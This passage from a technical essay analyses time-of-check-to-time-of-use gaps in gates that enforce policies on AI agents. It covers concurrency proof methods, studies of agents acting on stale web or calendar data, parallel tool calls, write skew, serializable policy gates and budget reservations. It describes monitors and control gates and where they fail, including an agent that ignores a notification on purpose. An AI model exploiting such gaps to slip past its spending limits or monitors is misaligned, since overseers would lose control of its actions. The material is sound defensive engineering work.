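The converse also holds for a gate that allows every admissible action. Suppose some series of outside changes makes P false after the gate has allowed a. One of those changes must have turned P from true to false, and the gate would have allowed a in the state just before that change. That state, the action and that change satisfy the repaired assumption, so the split gate fails on some run. Soundness and stability over the reachable states are therefore equivalent for such a gate.

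Whether a condition is stable depends on what else can happen, so no one can judge it from the wording of the policy alone. "Publish only after the embargo has ended" is stable as long as nobody can extend the embargo, because time moves in one direction. "Use the discount code only before it expires" is unstable because the passage of time alone can make the condition false. A cap on single transfers is stable if the bank executes the same request that the gate checked, because the cap depends only on the request. The condition "the account holds at least k" is unstable if other people can withdraw money, but stable if they can only pay it in.

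The gate can sometimes replace an unstable condition with a stricter one that is stable. Let b be the balance of an account and r the amount that other people may still withdraw today, and assume that the bank enforces that limit. Instead of b ≥ k, the gate checks

b − r ≥ k.

If someone else withdraws x, both b and r fall by x, so b − r stays the same. The stricter condition is therefore stable, and it implies b ≥ k because r is never negative. If the balance is 500 and others may still withdraw 200, the gate allows the agent to transfer at most 300. Even if others withdraw the full 200 before the transfer happens, 300 remains. The drawback is that the gate refuses a transfer of 400, which would have been fine on most days. Under Fernandez's definitions, a gate may not refuse an admissible action, so this one would have to escalate such requests. He accepts, however, that split gates can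 be useful where people define admissibility conservatively.

Another option is to change which moment the policy refers to. In Fernandez's example of a revoked role, the gate approves an editor's request, an administrator removes the editor's role, and the write then runs. He counts the write as inadmissible. Some organizations might accept the rule "the person was an editor when the gate approved the request". That condition is about the past, so nothing later can make it false. But it is a weaker guarantee, and the people responsible for the policy should decide whether it is acceptable. Whoever writes the proof shouldn't make that change just to get the proof to work.

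### Interference freedom and rely conditions

Stability has been part of the theory of concurrent programs since Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, extended Tony Hoare's proof method to programs that run in parallel. In Hoare's method, the author writes assertions about the variables between the statements of a program and shows that each statement leads from one assertion to the next. Susan Owicki's idea, which she developed in her doctoral thesis under David Gries, was to prove each process separately and then compare the proofs. If no statement in one process can make an assertion in another's proof false, the proofs are *interference-free*, and both remain valid when the processes run together. For each assertion P in one proof and each statement T in another process, the author has to show:

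{P and pre-T} T {P}

This means that if P and T's own precondition both hold before T runs, then P still holds afterwards.

Suppose x starts at 0, one process adds 1 to it and another adds 2, and each addition is a single step. We want to prove that x ends at 3. A natural first assertion for the process that adds 1 is "x = 0", but the other process can make that false, so we weaken it to "x = 0 or x = 2". Similarly, the process that adds 2 starts with "x = 0 or x = 1". If both assertions hold when the second process adds 2, x must be 0 and becomes 2, so "x = 0 or x = 2" is still true. After its own addition, the first process has "x = 1 or x = 3" and the second has "x = 2 or x = 3". When both have finished, both of these assertions hold, so x must be 3.

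For a split gate, the assertion between the check and the effect is "this action is admissible", and the environment is the other process. Interference freedom requires that no environment action make this assertion false, which is the definition of stability. The precondition of T matters here too. If an administrator's program locks a file only when no approved write is waiting, "the file is unlocked" is stable during the gap, even though the program locks files at other times.

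Lamport, in a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, writes that for about ten years hardly anyone understood that the Owicki–Gries method was one way of structuring the proof of a global invariant. For a gate, we can write the invariant out:

*If the gate has allowed an action and its effect has not yet happened, the action is admissible in the current state.*

The ordinary induction over single steps covers this case. The check makes the invariant true for the new action, the effect relies on it, and every environment action has to preserve it. To test an atomic proof against a split gate, an author writes the check and the effect as two actions, adds the environment's actions to the list, and tries to prove the invariant. If the proof fails at an environment action in a reachable state, that action is the outside change that breaks the gate.

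The Owicki–Gries check needs the text of every other process, and nobody has the full text of a bank, a website or a company's staff. In 1981 Cliff Jones introduced the *rely-guarantee* method, which replaces that text with two conditions for each process. The *rely condition* describes the changes that a process can tolerate from others, and the *guarantee condition* limits the changes it makes itself. In the version that Vafeiadis and colleagues use, a process's precondition P must survive every change that the rely condition R allows:

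P before the change, and R, together imply P after the change.

This is stability again, with R defining the possible interference. The proof writer then shows that each process keeps its guarantee as long as its rely condition holds, and that each process's guarantee implies the rely conditions of all the others. Vafeiadis and colleagues proved several shared-list programs correct by hand this way, including designs that edit the list with very little locking.

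For a gate, the rely condition is a written list of limits on what the rest of the world may do during the gap. It might include "other programs never lock this file" or "other account holders withdraw at most r". Each item is a claim about a particular program or group of people, so a reviewer can ask who enforces it. Fernandez's environment corresponds to a rely condition that allows every environment action at any time. A narrower rely condition makes more gates provably safe. The proof still assumes nothing about how the agent chooses its actions, but it now assumes that everyone else stays within the listed limits, and it fails if they don't.

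### How often agents act on outdated facts

Two studies have measured TOCTOU gaps in agents built on language models. In both, the first check is usually the model's reading of a record or web page, and no separate gate repeats it. The gap includes the time the model takes to think, so it can last for seconds.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. They took the tasks from an existing test environment, keeping only those that need at least two tool calls. They labelled 56 tasks as vulnerable by hand, because the correct solution reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts as if it hadn't changed. The label means that a task creates an opportunity for failure, which may not lead to harm in a given run.

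Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check now and act later. It reduced the number of tasks with vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second is a monitor that looks for risky pairs of tool calls. It found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the correct solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Lilienthal and Hong explain that the monitor uses only descriptions of the tools, while their own labelling also took the request and the plan into account. The third defence fuses two tool calls into one operation, which removes the model's reasoning step between them.

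With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. This is a different measure from the count of vulnerable plans, but the initial 12% is still hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans (83%) that were vulnerable at the start. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain how they counted the executed trajectories. They may have counted a trajectory as vulnerable only if the monitor flagged it. A monitor that finds 14% of 56 vulnerable cases and raises no false alarms would flag 8 of the 66 tasks, which is 12%. If so, the 8% figure could omit many vulnerable trajectories.

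The fused tools had a clearer effect, shortening the average gap between the two calls from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused operation as atomic, and it is atomic with respect to the model, which can't act or change its plan between the two calls. Other programs can still change the calendar or the account during those 0.08 seconds, unless the service that stores the data prevents this.

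Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. In some cases the layout of the page changed while the agent was planning. In others a price or a stock level changed, or a time limit ran out. For example, an agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. It saw a price of $500 and decided to buy, but the price rose to $700 before it clicked.

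All ten agents failed in all nine cases that involved a changing value or a time limit. Seven of them also failed in all five cases with a changing layout, while the other three passed all five. Those three identify a target by its place in the page's structure rather than its position on the screen, so they can still find a button that has moved. If the button disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. This makes the condition "this click goes to the right button" stable, but the price next to the button can still change.

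Jiang and colleagues then added a defence to one of the agents that had failed every case. A monitor records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the agent plans. Immediately before the action, the software checks this record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case led to a failure without the defence, and a warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. With the monitor, there were no failures.

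The monitor is still a split gate, because browsers have no general way to keep a page from changing while an agent acts, and they report changes with a slight delay. Jiang and colleagues measured a remaining gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning, and they state that the defence doesn't achieve strict atomicity. The monitor also cancels some harmless actions, because many pages change constantly, for example when new advertisements appear. The researchers found that it adds less than 0.05 seconds to each action, but they don't report how often it stops useful work, which matters because a gate that cancelled every action would also have had no failures.

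To test the remaining gap, Jiang and colleagues ran two series of 1,000 trials with deliberately timed changes to the page. The agent acted on outdated information twice in one series and three times in the other. At that combined rate of 0.25%, 140 runs would pass without a failure about 70% of the time, so a gate that fails this often would probably still produce the perfect result in the main experiment.

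These trials are strong evidence that a short gap is much less dangerous than a long one. If an accidental price change would cost a user a few dollars, a failure rate well below one percent may be good enough. But the rate was measured on particular pages, with particular delays and ways of timing the change, and it could be higher elsewhere. A universal guarantee also has to hold for an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.25% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand attempts would be about 92%.

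## When several actions are in progress at once

An agent that nobody disturbs can still act on outdated facts if it starts a second action before the first has finished. Agents that share a budget can too, even if every change to the budget passes through the gate. In both cases, the interference comes from the effect of another approved action.

When 9 of 10 credits are spent, a transfer of 1 credit is admissible, but it becomes inadmissible if another transfer of 1 credit goes through first. The condition "spent + 1 ≤ 10" is therefore not stable, and a split gate can't depend on it. A rely condition that limits only outsiders, such as other account holders, misses this case. It must also limit the agent's own unfinished transfers.

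### Several tool calls in one turn

A language model acts by writing a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The application around the model runs the tool and returns the result. Anthropic's documentation page *Parallel tool use* explains that Claude models may put several calls in one response by default. The application has to return all the results together, so the model commits to the second call before it sees the result of the first. The interface sets no order, so the application can run the calls at the same time, one after another, or in some mix of the two. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to assume that a response contains several calls.

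Anthropic advises that independent, read-only calls are usually safe to run in parallel, while tools with side effects or shared state may be better run in sequence. It also suggests prompting the model to batch only independent calls. This would probably not help with the budget, because a transfer from Alice's account and one from Bob's look independent. Only the spending rule connects them, and the model may not have been given that rule.

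Both companies offer a setting that limits a response to one call. This prevents overlap within a response. It also prevents overlap between responses if the application waits for each effect to finish before asking the model to continue. The setting doesn't prevent overlap with a second agent or a second session of the same agent.

Developers have good reasons to leave parallel calls on. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 web research tasks. With one call per turn, it solved 66% for $102.50, averaging 1,523 seconds per task. With three, it solved 68% for $65.70, averaging 904 seconds. The tools only searched and read web pages, so the test doesn't show whether parallel payments are safe.

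Lin and colleagues write an ordinary run as a series of triples (Rₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ), where R is the model's reasoning, A its action and O the resulting observation. With parallel calls, the single action Aₜ becomes a set {Aₜ⁽¹⁾, …, Aₜ⁽ᵐ⁾}. A proof about single actions defines the next state T(s, a) for one action a, but not T(s, {a, b}) for two at once. If the application sends the calls through an atomic gate one at a time, the proof covers them in any order. But if the gate checks every call against s before any of them takes effect, the result may be one that no sequence of gated calls could produce, such as two transfers taking the total from 9 to 11.

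### Counting the orders

Let a₁ and a₂ be the check and effect of Alice's transfer, and b₁ and b₂ those of Bob's. The effect adds 1 credit to the total if the check passed, and otherwise does nothing. Each check has to come before its own effect, which leaves six interleavings:

| Order | Alice's check reads | Bob's check reads | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ a₂ b₁ b₂ | 9 | 10, refused | 10 |
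| a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| a₁ b₁ b₂ a₂ | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| b₁ a₁ a₂ b₂ | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| b₁ a₁ b₂ a₂ | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| b₁ b₂ a₁ a₂ | 10, refused | 9 | 10 |

With two transfers, four of the six possible orders overspend the budget. The share of safe orders shrinks as the number of transfers grows. Suppose n transfers spend 1 credit each and the budget has room for only one. Their 2n steps would have (2n)! orders without restrictions, but each transfer's check has to come before its effect. This halves the number of orders once for each transfer, leaving (2n)!/2ⁿ.

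The first step is always a check, and it passes. Any other check also passes if it comes before the first effect. The limit therefore holds only if the transfer that checks first also takes effect immediately afterwards. Its effect can occupy any of the remaining 2n − 1 positions, and each position leaves the same number of arrangements for the other transfers, namely (2n − 2)!/2ⁿ⁻¹. Only one of those positions is safe, so the safe share of all orders is

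1/(2n − 1).

With two transfers, 2 of the 6 possible orders are safe, and with three, 18 of 90 are. Of the other 72 orders for three transfers, 36 bring the total to 11 and 36 bring it to 12. With ten transfers, 1 in 19 orders is safe.

These figures are counts of orders, not probabilities, because a real system doesn't choose among the orders at random. If requests arrive an hour apart and each takes a second, almost every run will be safe. But if an application launches both calls at once, both checks will often finish before either effect occurs, and most runs may fail.

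In the table, each effect adds to the current total. Some programs instead store the sum they computed during the check. Both transfers then store 10, so the recorded total stays within the limit although 11 credits have left the accounts. This is a *lost update*, like the lost increment in the MIT handout. A monitor that watches only the recorded total will miss the violation.

### Write skew

Many programs calculate a total by adding up the entries in a log each time they need it. In such a program, Alice's transfer changes her balance and adds one log entry, while Bob's changes his balance and adds another, so neither overwrites what the other has written. This pattern, which database researchers call *write skew*, occurs when two operations read overlapping data, write to different places, and together break a rule that each would follow alone.

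Some common protections don't prevent write skew. Giving each agent its own files or accounts to write to prevents lost updates, but Alice and Bob already write to separate accounts. Running each payment as a database transaction helps only if the database isolates transactions strictly enough. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists six standard levels of isolation. The third strongest, snapshot isolation, shows each transaction the database as it was when the transaction began, and blocks a commit if another transaction has since changed the same item. Alice's and Bob's transfers change different items, so both can commit. The next level up, serializable isolation, rules out write skew by requiring the same result as running the transactions one at a time in some order. A reviewer who hears that payments "run in a transaction" should ask which isolation level the database uses.

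Yang and colleagues argue that many failures of multi-agent systems are of this general type. In their main example, one coding agent reads a file and starts writing code that calls a function in it. While the first agent is thinking, a second agent renames the function. Each agent does its job correctly, but the program no longer works. Here too, the time a model spends thinking lengthens the gap between reading the file and acting on it.

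Some of their evidence supports this well. A coding system called CAID scored 63.3% when each agent worked in its own copy of the files and 55.5% when they did not. A single agent scored 57.2%. They also count "inter-agent misalignment", which accounts for 36.9% of failures in another study, as a concurrency problem. But that category includes agents that ignore another agent's input or fail to ask for clarification, which can happen even when only one agent acts at a time.

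### Policy-state serializability

An atomic gate could handle all actions one at a time, but unrelated actions would have to wait for each other. Peng and Wu let actions overlap as long as the outcome matches that of a run without overlap. They apply this requirement to the *policy state*, which contains only the facts that policies depend on, such as budgets, spending histories and approvals.

Take all the operations that have ended in "allow" or "deny". The run satisfies *policy-state serializability* if there is a way to put these operations in a single line that meets five conditions:

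1. If one operation ended before another began, it comes earlier in the line.
2. Each decision is the one the policies give for the policy state just before the operation's place in the line.
3. Each allowed operation has its effect at that place.
4. Denied operations have no effect.
5. The line produces the same effects and the same final policy state as the actual run.

The overspending runs fail condition 2. Whichever transfer comes second in the line, the total before it is 10, so the policy would deny that transfer, but the gate allowed it.

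Condition 1 prevents us from treating a gate's decision based on old facts as an earlier action. Suppose an administrator revokes an editor's role at noon, and the gate allows the editor to make a change at one o'clock. Without condition 1, we could order the change before the revocation and call the run correct. Condition 1 allows either order only for operations that overlap in time.

The definition is stricter than necessary to enforce a spending limit, because condition 2 also applies to denials. If a refund frees a credit while the gate is refusing a transfer based on the old total, the refusal may violate the condition even though it can't cause overspending. The stricter rule is useful for audits because every recorded decision then has a state that justifies it.

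To enforce the condition, a gate must identify which operations can affect each other. Database systems usually compare what the operations themselves read and write. Peng and Wu also include what the *policy* reads. For operation i, let Rᵢᴾ be the facts its policy reads, and let Rᵢᴱ and Wᵢᴱ be the facts its effect reads and writes. Operations i and j have a *policy-induced conflict* if Wᵢᴱ overlaps Rⱼᴾ. Alice's transfer changes the team's spending, which the policy for Bob's transfer reads, so the two transfers conflict even though they use different accounts.

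MasuGate gives these facts names called *scopes*, such as "team-budget:research". Before it evaluates a policy, it works out the operation's scopes and protects them until the decision and any effect are final. The declared scopes have to cover everything relevant:

Rᵢᴾ ∪ Rᵢᴱ ∪ Wᵢᴱ ⊆ scopesᵢ.

An unnecessary scope only makes some operations wait, but a missing one can break the guarantee. Suppose a company adds a policy that limits transfers based on total company spending. It declares a company scope for transfers but not for withdrawals, forgetting that they also count toward the total. A withdrawal by one team and a transfer by another then share no scope, so the withdrawal can happen between the transfer's check and its effect. A new policy can thus create conflicts between actions whose code hasn't changed. MasuGate rejects an action if the function that lists its scopes is missing,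 but it can't verify that the list is complete.

Peng and Wu's theorem states that every history of finished operations satisfies policy-state serializability if complete mediation holds and three other assumptions are met. Policies must be well typed and bounded, so that the gate can determine in advance which facts they may read. Scopes must cover all dependencies. The gate must also keep conflicting operations apart, reserve what they need, or confirm that nothing relevant has changed before it makes a decision final.

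The proof assigns each operation a single moment, which is when its effect commits if the operation is allowed, or when the gate records the denial if it is denied. This moment always falls between the operation's start and end, so ordering operations by their moments satisfies condition 1. If a concurrent operation's effect could change a fact that operation i's policy reads, the two operations share a scope, and the gate doesn't let that effect go unnoticed between i's check and i's moment. The policy therefore reads the same facts as it would at i's place in the order, and gives the same decision. The remaining conditions follow because the order uses the actual commits and denials. The budget proof, which was about an atomic gate, now covers the policy state after every commit.

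MasuGate's first check uses the operation's "admission time", and a rolling total counts only effects up to the time of evaluation. Suppose Bob's request receives an admission time and then waits for the budget scope while Alice's transfer commits. If the gate then evaluates Bob's request as of his admission time, the total leaves out Alice's transfer and both pass. The experiments show no such failure, so the prototype presumably reads the clock once it has the scope. Anyone who builds a gate from the written definition should make sure it does the same.

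### What happened with 256 transfers

Peng and Wu tested several gates with 256 transfers against one budget that had room for 50. They ran each test five times. A *stale authorization* is an "allow" decision that the gate acts on after the facts behind it have changed.

| Gate | Transfers committed, on average | Most stale authorizations in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then act, without protection | 79.4 | 30 |
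| Cedar policy engine, with the total supplied by the application | 80.8 | 31 |
| One lock for all operations | 50 | 0 |
| Transaction written by hand | 50 | 0 |
| MasuGate, in both of its main modes | 50 | 0 |

Cedar applied the rule correctly to the total it received, but the application made the payment afterwards as a separate step.

The unprotected gates overspent by about 30 transfers, not by 206, because later checks could see the transfers that had already taken effect. We can work out a bound on the excess. Suppose at most m transfers are in progress at once, none is larger than K, and the limit is L. At the last check that passed, the total plus the requested amount was at most L. After that, only transfers already in progress can add to the total, and apart from the one just checked there are at most m − 1 of them. The total therefore never exceeds

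L + (m − 1)K.

Peng and Wu used 32 clients in two of their other tests. If 32 clients each had one transfer in progress here, the bound would be 50 + 31 = 81 transfers, which fits the results. The bound also gives a weaker way to use a split gate safely, which is to enforce the limit L − (m − 1)K instead of L. This requires something to enforce m and K, and it may leave part of the budget unspent.

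A separate test compared the speed of different ways to protect transfers, using 512 transfers from 32 clients spread over 16 scopes. When the protected work took almost no time, MasuGate handled 88.9 transfers per second, the same as the handwritten transaction and 13% fewer than a single lock for everything. When each transfer had to hold its protection for 10 milliseconds, MasuGate handled 86.4 per second, 7% fewer than the handwritten transaction but 64% more than the single lock, which handled 52.7. All the gates in this test were safe, so it doesn't measure how much speed a developer loses by adding protection to an unprotected gate.

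The gain over the single lock depends on transfers using different scopes. In this test, two random transfers did so 94% of the time. If all transfers draw on one budget, they must run one at a time in MasuGate as well. A protected interval of d seconds then allows at most 1/d transfers per second, so a payment service that takes two seconds to respond would limit the whole team to one transfer every two seconds.

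Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing process with scripted agents, in which each purchase had to satisfy several rules at once. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a built-in cost guard that checks and charges each agent's daily cost in one step, and no run exceeded that limit. But this atomic check did not protect the team budget or the inventory, which the toolkit checked separately from the purchases, and both ended up in violation in every run. On average, the toolkit completed 71.6 purchases, of which 12.6 were stale, while MasuGate completed 70.6, all of them valid.

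### When actions need no coordination

Some actions can overlap freely without breaking the invariant. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, give an exact test for this. Imagine two copies of a database that start from the same valid state. Each carries out its own actions and keeps the invariant true locally, without contacting the other. Later, a merge combines their changes. The actions are *invariant confluent* if the merged state always satisfies the invariant. In symbols, for all states Dᵢ and Dⱼ that the copies can reach from a common ancestor,

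I(Dᵢ ⊔ Dⱼ) is true,

where ⊔ is the merge and I is the invariant.

The budget fails this test for transfers. Both copies start at 9, each adds 1 and reaches a valid total of 10, and the merge gives 11. It passes for refunds, because subtracting from a total can't push it over an upper limit. Whether coordination is necessary depends on the rule and the action together:

| Rule | Action | Coordination needed? |
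|---|---|---|
| Total stays below a maximum | Add to it | Yes |
| Total stays below a maximum | Subtract from it | No |
| Balance stays above a minimum | Deposit | No |
| Balance stays above a minimum | Withdraw | Yes |
| Every user has a different ID | Choose a particular ID | Yes |
| Every user has a different ID | Accept any free ID | No, if each copy has its own range |
| At least one user remains | Delete a user | Yes |

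An application can use the same test on a batch of tool calls. If the actions are invariant confluent, the application can check each one against the state at the start of the turn and then run them together. Their effects have to combine as the merge assumes, for example by adding to a total rather than overwriting it.

Bailis and colleagues prove that invariant confluence is sufficient and necessary for a system to avoid coordination, always keep the invariant, and eventually bring its copies into agreement. Sufficiency is simple to prove, since each copy can check its own actions and the merge preserves the invariant. To prove necessity, they take two series of actions that are valid separately but not together, and cut the connection between the copies so that neither can detect whether the other has acted. If both commit, the merged state breaks the invariant, and if one waits for the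 other, the system is no longer avoiding coordination.

The necessary half holds only if each copy must commit every action that is valid on that copy's data, unless the action aborts itself. If gates may refuse more often, we could assign the last credit to Alice's gate in advance and none to Bob's. Each gate could then decide alone and the limit would hold, but Bob's gate would refuse his transfer even if Alice never spent anything. Dividing a range of IDs among copies works the same way, with less waste because IDs are plentiful.

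Avoiding coordination can save a lot of time. Bailis and colleagues calculate that two servers in Virginia and Oregon that must agree on each transaction can commit only about 12 conflicting transactions per second. On TPC-C, a standard database benchmark, 10 of the 12 invariants passed their test, and their prototype processed 12.7 million orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best. A short lock barely slows a single agent that thinks for ten seconds, so these savings matter more for a gate that serves many agents in different regions.

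The method protects only the invariants that someone has written down. Bailis and colleagues recommend serializable transactions to anyone who can't be sure that the list is complete. Deciding whether actions pass the test can also be hard, a problem that Whittaker and Hellerstein later took up in *Interactive Checks for Coordination Avoidance*. A sensible first step is to look for two single actions that clash, because every failure Bailis and colleagues found could be reduced to such a pair. The search has to include all reachable starting states, since two transfers of 1 credit are harmless when the total is 8 but clash when it is 9.

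### Agents that repair their own work

A gate that satisfies policy-state serializability protects the facts that its policies read, but not everything an agent has relied on. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with two agents working on a Kubernetes cluster, where a faulty update has left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A lists the services and repairs the three. Agent B reads the version of one of them before A repairs it, and creates a trial copy of that service after A has made its list. Both agents report success, but the trial copy runs the bad version and will later receive some of the real traffic.

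Running the two tasks one after the other, in either order, would not have produced this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the good version, and if B had gone first, A would have found the copy and repaired it. This is write skew again, because each agent read something the other was about to change and they wrote to different objects. If no policy mentions versions, there is no basis for a gate to stop either agent. Lyu and colleagues therefore want the agents' entire tasks to be serializable, which makes each task, including all its reading and thinking, one large step.

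Databases usually achieve this in one of two ways. With *two-phase locking*, each agent locks whatever it reads or writes until its task is done. With *optimistic concurrency control*, agents work freely, but an agent has to start again if something it read has changed. Agents read widely and work for minutes, so they either block each other or throw away a lot of work. CoAgent instead tells an agent what has changed and lets it repair its own work:

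1. When the tasks start, CoAgent ranks the agents. The final result has to match a run in which they work one at a time in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, CoAgent gives it the value left by agents of equal or lower rank and hides later agents' changes.
3. Writes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent's write arrives late, CoAgent undoes the later writes and reapplies changes in the right order where necessary. To make this possible, each tool that allows it comes with a way to reverse its effects.
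4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether its plan is affected and corrects only the relevant actions.

With A ranked before B, B received a notification when A repaired the service, then corrected the trial copy with one more call. The correction took 6.4 seconds. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other.

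Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that, once all agents have finished and no notifications remain, the final state is the one the ranked order would have left. The proof makes three assumptions. First, each agent succeeds when it works alone from a suitable starting state. Second, each agent acts only through registered tools that declare what they read and write, and it processes each notification before acting again. Third, a notified agent correctly judges whether the change matters and repairs exactly the actions that depended on it.

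The last assumption is about how the agent thinks, so the proof is not agent-agnostic. It does not cover an agent that ignores a notification, by mistake or on purpose. The second assumption can also depend on a model's judgment. When an agent needs a new tool, CoAgent can have a second language model write the tool and declare what the tool reads and writes. A missing declaration has the same effect as a missing scope in MasuGate.

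The experiments used ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials each and an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | 13% of trials correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the tokens |
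| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Correctness about 5% below one agent at a time, 1.15 times the tokens |

In 5 of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received the right notification but misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. A stronger model may do better, as Lyu and colleagues expect, but safety would still depend on an assumption about the model. CoAgent's speed and accuracy look attractive for routine maintenance, but they are not enough for a spending limit that has to hold against any agent.

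An invariant has to hold after every step, but CoAgent guarantees a correct state only at the end. The trial copy ran the bad version for several seconds before B repaired it, which was harmless because the copy wasn't yet receiving traffic. An irreversible action, such as a payment or an external email, can't be repaired later, so CoAgent blocks the call until every agent earlier in the order has finished its task. A later agent may therefore wait minutes to make a payment that an atomic gate could have checked and completed at once.

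## When effects arrive late, repeat or survive a stop

A gate can keep overlapping actions apart and still lose track of an effect after sending it. When an agent pays someone through a bank, the action has five stages:

1. *Request:* the agent proposes the transfer.
2. *Decision:* the gate reads the state and allows the transfer.
3. *Dispatch:* the gate, or a tool acting on its decision, sends the order to the bank.
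4. *Commit:* the bank makes the transfer.
5. *Acknowledgement:* the bank's reply arrives, and the gate records the result.

The one-step budget proof merges the last four stages. Its guard represents the decision, and its assignment represents both the payment and the record of that payment. Fernandez's split gate separates the decision from the effect but still treats dispatch, commit and acknowledgement as one step, so the gate's records always match what has happened.

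Once the stages are separate, the transfer is a pending effect from the decision until the bank commits it. The gate usually can't recall an order, so its own commit point is dispatch, even if the bank takes a day to act. Between the bank's commit and its acknowledgement, the transfer has happened but the records don't show it. The gate can't distinguish this period from the one between dispatch and the bank's commit, because in both it has sent an order and received no reply.

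### An invariant over pending effects

Suppose the limit is 10 and spending is at 9. A refund of 3 and a charge of 2 are both pending. A gate that counts both as done calculates 9 − 3 + 2 = 8. If the refund arrives first, spending falls to 6 and then rises to 8. But if the charge arrives first, spending reaches 11, and it stays there if the refund never arrives.

The condition "spending is at most 10" is true at the start and true of the expected total. It fails the induction as soon as landing becomes a step of its own, because landing the charge leads from 9 to 11. The proof needs a stronger invariant:

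*The limit holds now, and it would still hold after any subset of the pending effects had landed, in any order that can occur.*

The example is safe if the software sends the charge only after the bank has confirmed the refund, because then the charge can't land first.

With this invariant, landing an effect needs no check. When a pending effect e lands, any series of landings that can follow was already covered as the rest of a series that began with e. Checks are needed instead for the step that adds a new pending effect, and for any other action that changes the total or the limit directly.

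*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) gives databases a rule of this kind. The database grants an update only if it can carry it out at any later time, in any order with any subset of the updates it has already granted, and only if the new update won't violate a condition that an earlier one depends on. O'Neil notes that a system could, if necessary, try every order. Ten pending effects can occur in 9,864,101 possible sequences, including those in which some effects never occur.

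Additions and subtractions are much easier, because their order doesn't affect the total. The database only has to keep the range of possible totals. In the example, the lowest is 6, with the refund and no charge, and the highest is 11, with the charge and no refund. The highest possible total has to stay within any upper limit, so pending charges count toward the limit and pending refunds don't.

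### Reservations

A gate can maintain this invariant by setting money aside before it sends an order. Let *reserved* be the sum of the largest amounts that all unfinished charges could cost. The new model has four actions:

- Reserve k: spent + reserved + k ≤ 10 → reserved := reserved + k
- Settle a charge that reserved k and cost c, where c ≤ k: spent := spent + c and reserved := reserved − k
- Release an unused reservation of k: reserved := reserved − k
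- Record a refund of k that has landed: spent := spent − k

The invariant is spent + reserved ≤ 10. The first action's guard preserves it directly. Settling changes the sum by c − k, which is never positive, and the other two actions only reduce the sum. Since reserved is never negative, spent never exceeds 10. In the example, the gate blocks a reservation of 2 while spending is 9. After the refund arrives, spending is 6, and the gate allows the charge because 6 + 2 = 8.

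The check and the reservation must still form one step, but that step is only arithmetic on the gate's own ledger, so the payment itself can happen later and take days. The reservation turns an unstable condition into a stable one, because other transfers can use up the free part of the budget but can't make "this transfer has 2 credits reserved" false.

*Pollard* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents and replaying their runs, applies the same inequality to several limits at once. A step may start only if settled use, all active reservations and the step's estimated use together fit within every limit that applies. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for language-model agents, also has a preflight check that rejects operations too large to fit. This check saves time but reserves nothing, so two operations can both pass it even if they don't fit together.

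All of this depends on c ≤ k. If a model call can cost more than the estimate, the settlement step can break the limit, so something has to enforce the estimate as a maximum while the call is running.

### When no reply comes

The induction above is about a ledger. It supports conclusions about the bank account only if every landed charge is covered by a settled entry or by a reservation at least as large. The ledger must therefore record a charge before it can land, and a refund only after it has landed.

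A timeout can break this link. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a user who authorizes two payments. A coordinating agent gives one to worker A and one to worker B, and B makes its payment. A sends an order, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software declares A dead and puts its payment back in the budget. B spends that one too, and then A's original payment goes through. Three payments have been made when the user authorized only two, although no worker ever received more than its parent had to give.

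At the moment of the timeout, the controller can't distinguish between a bank that never received the order and one whose reply is slow. Waiting longer doesn't change this. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a credit therefore moves into quarantine before the order leaves, and it can get out in only three ways:

- A success receipt moves the actual cost to "spent" and returns the rest.
- Proof that the order never took effect and never can returns the whole amount.
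- If neither ever arrives, the system can write the credit off permanently.

For the second route, the receiving service first installs a *fence*, a rule that it accepts no more orders from an earlier round of authorization. To free the credit, the service must also certify that it never accepted the order, because an order accepted before the fence may still be completed later.

Their main bound is that the actual cost of settled effects plus the maximum cost of all uncertain ones never exceeds the budget. *Agent libOS* likewise charges the maximum for an operation whose outcome it can't determine. In *Pollard*, by contrast, reservations are leases that can expire, because a worker may disappear. *Pollard* claims exact safety only for calls whose owners keep the lease until settlement, and it reports late completions separately.

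A lost reply also invites a retry. A reservation of 1 credit covers one transfer, so if the original and the retry both land, the account is 1 credit short. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same when software sends an order again, so that the service carries it out only once. This doesn't stop two orders with different keys from spending the same credit. Zhu and Wang list four conditions and show with small counterexamples that their bound needs each of them:

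- Each credit has only one owner at a time.
- Each reservation covers at most one effect.
- The receipt shows the complete cost.
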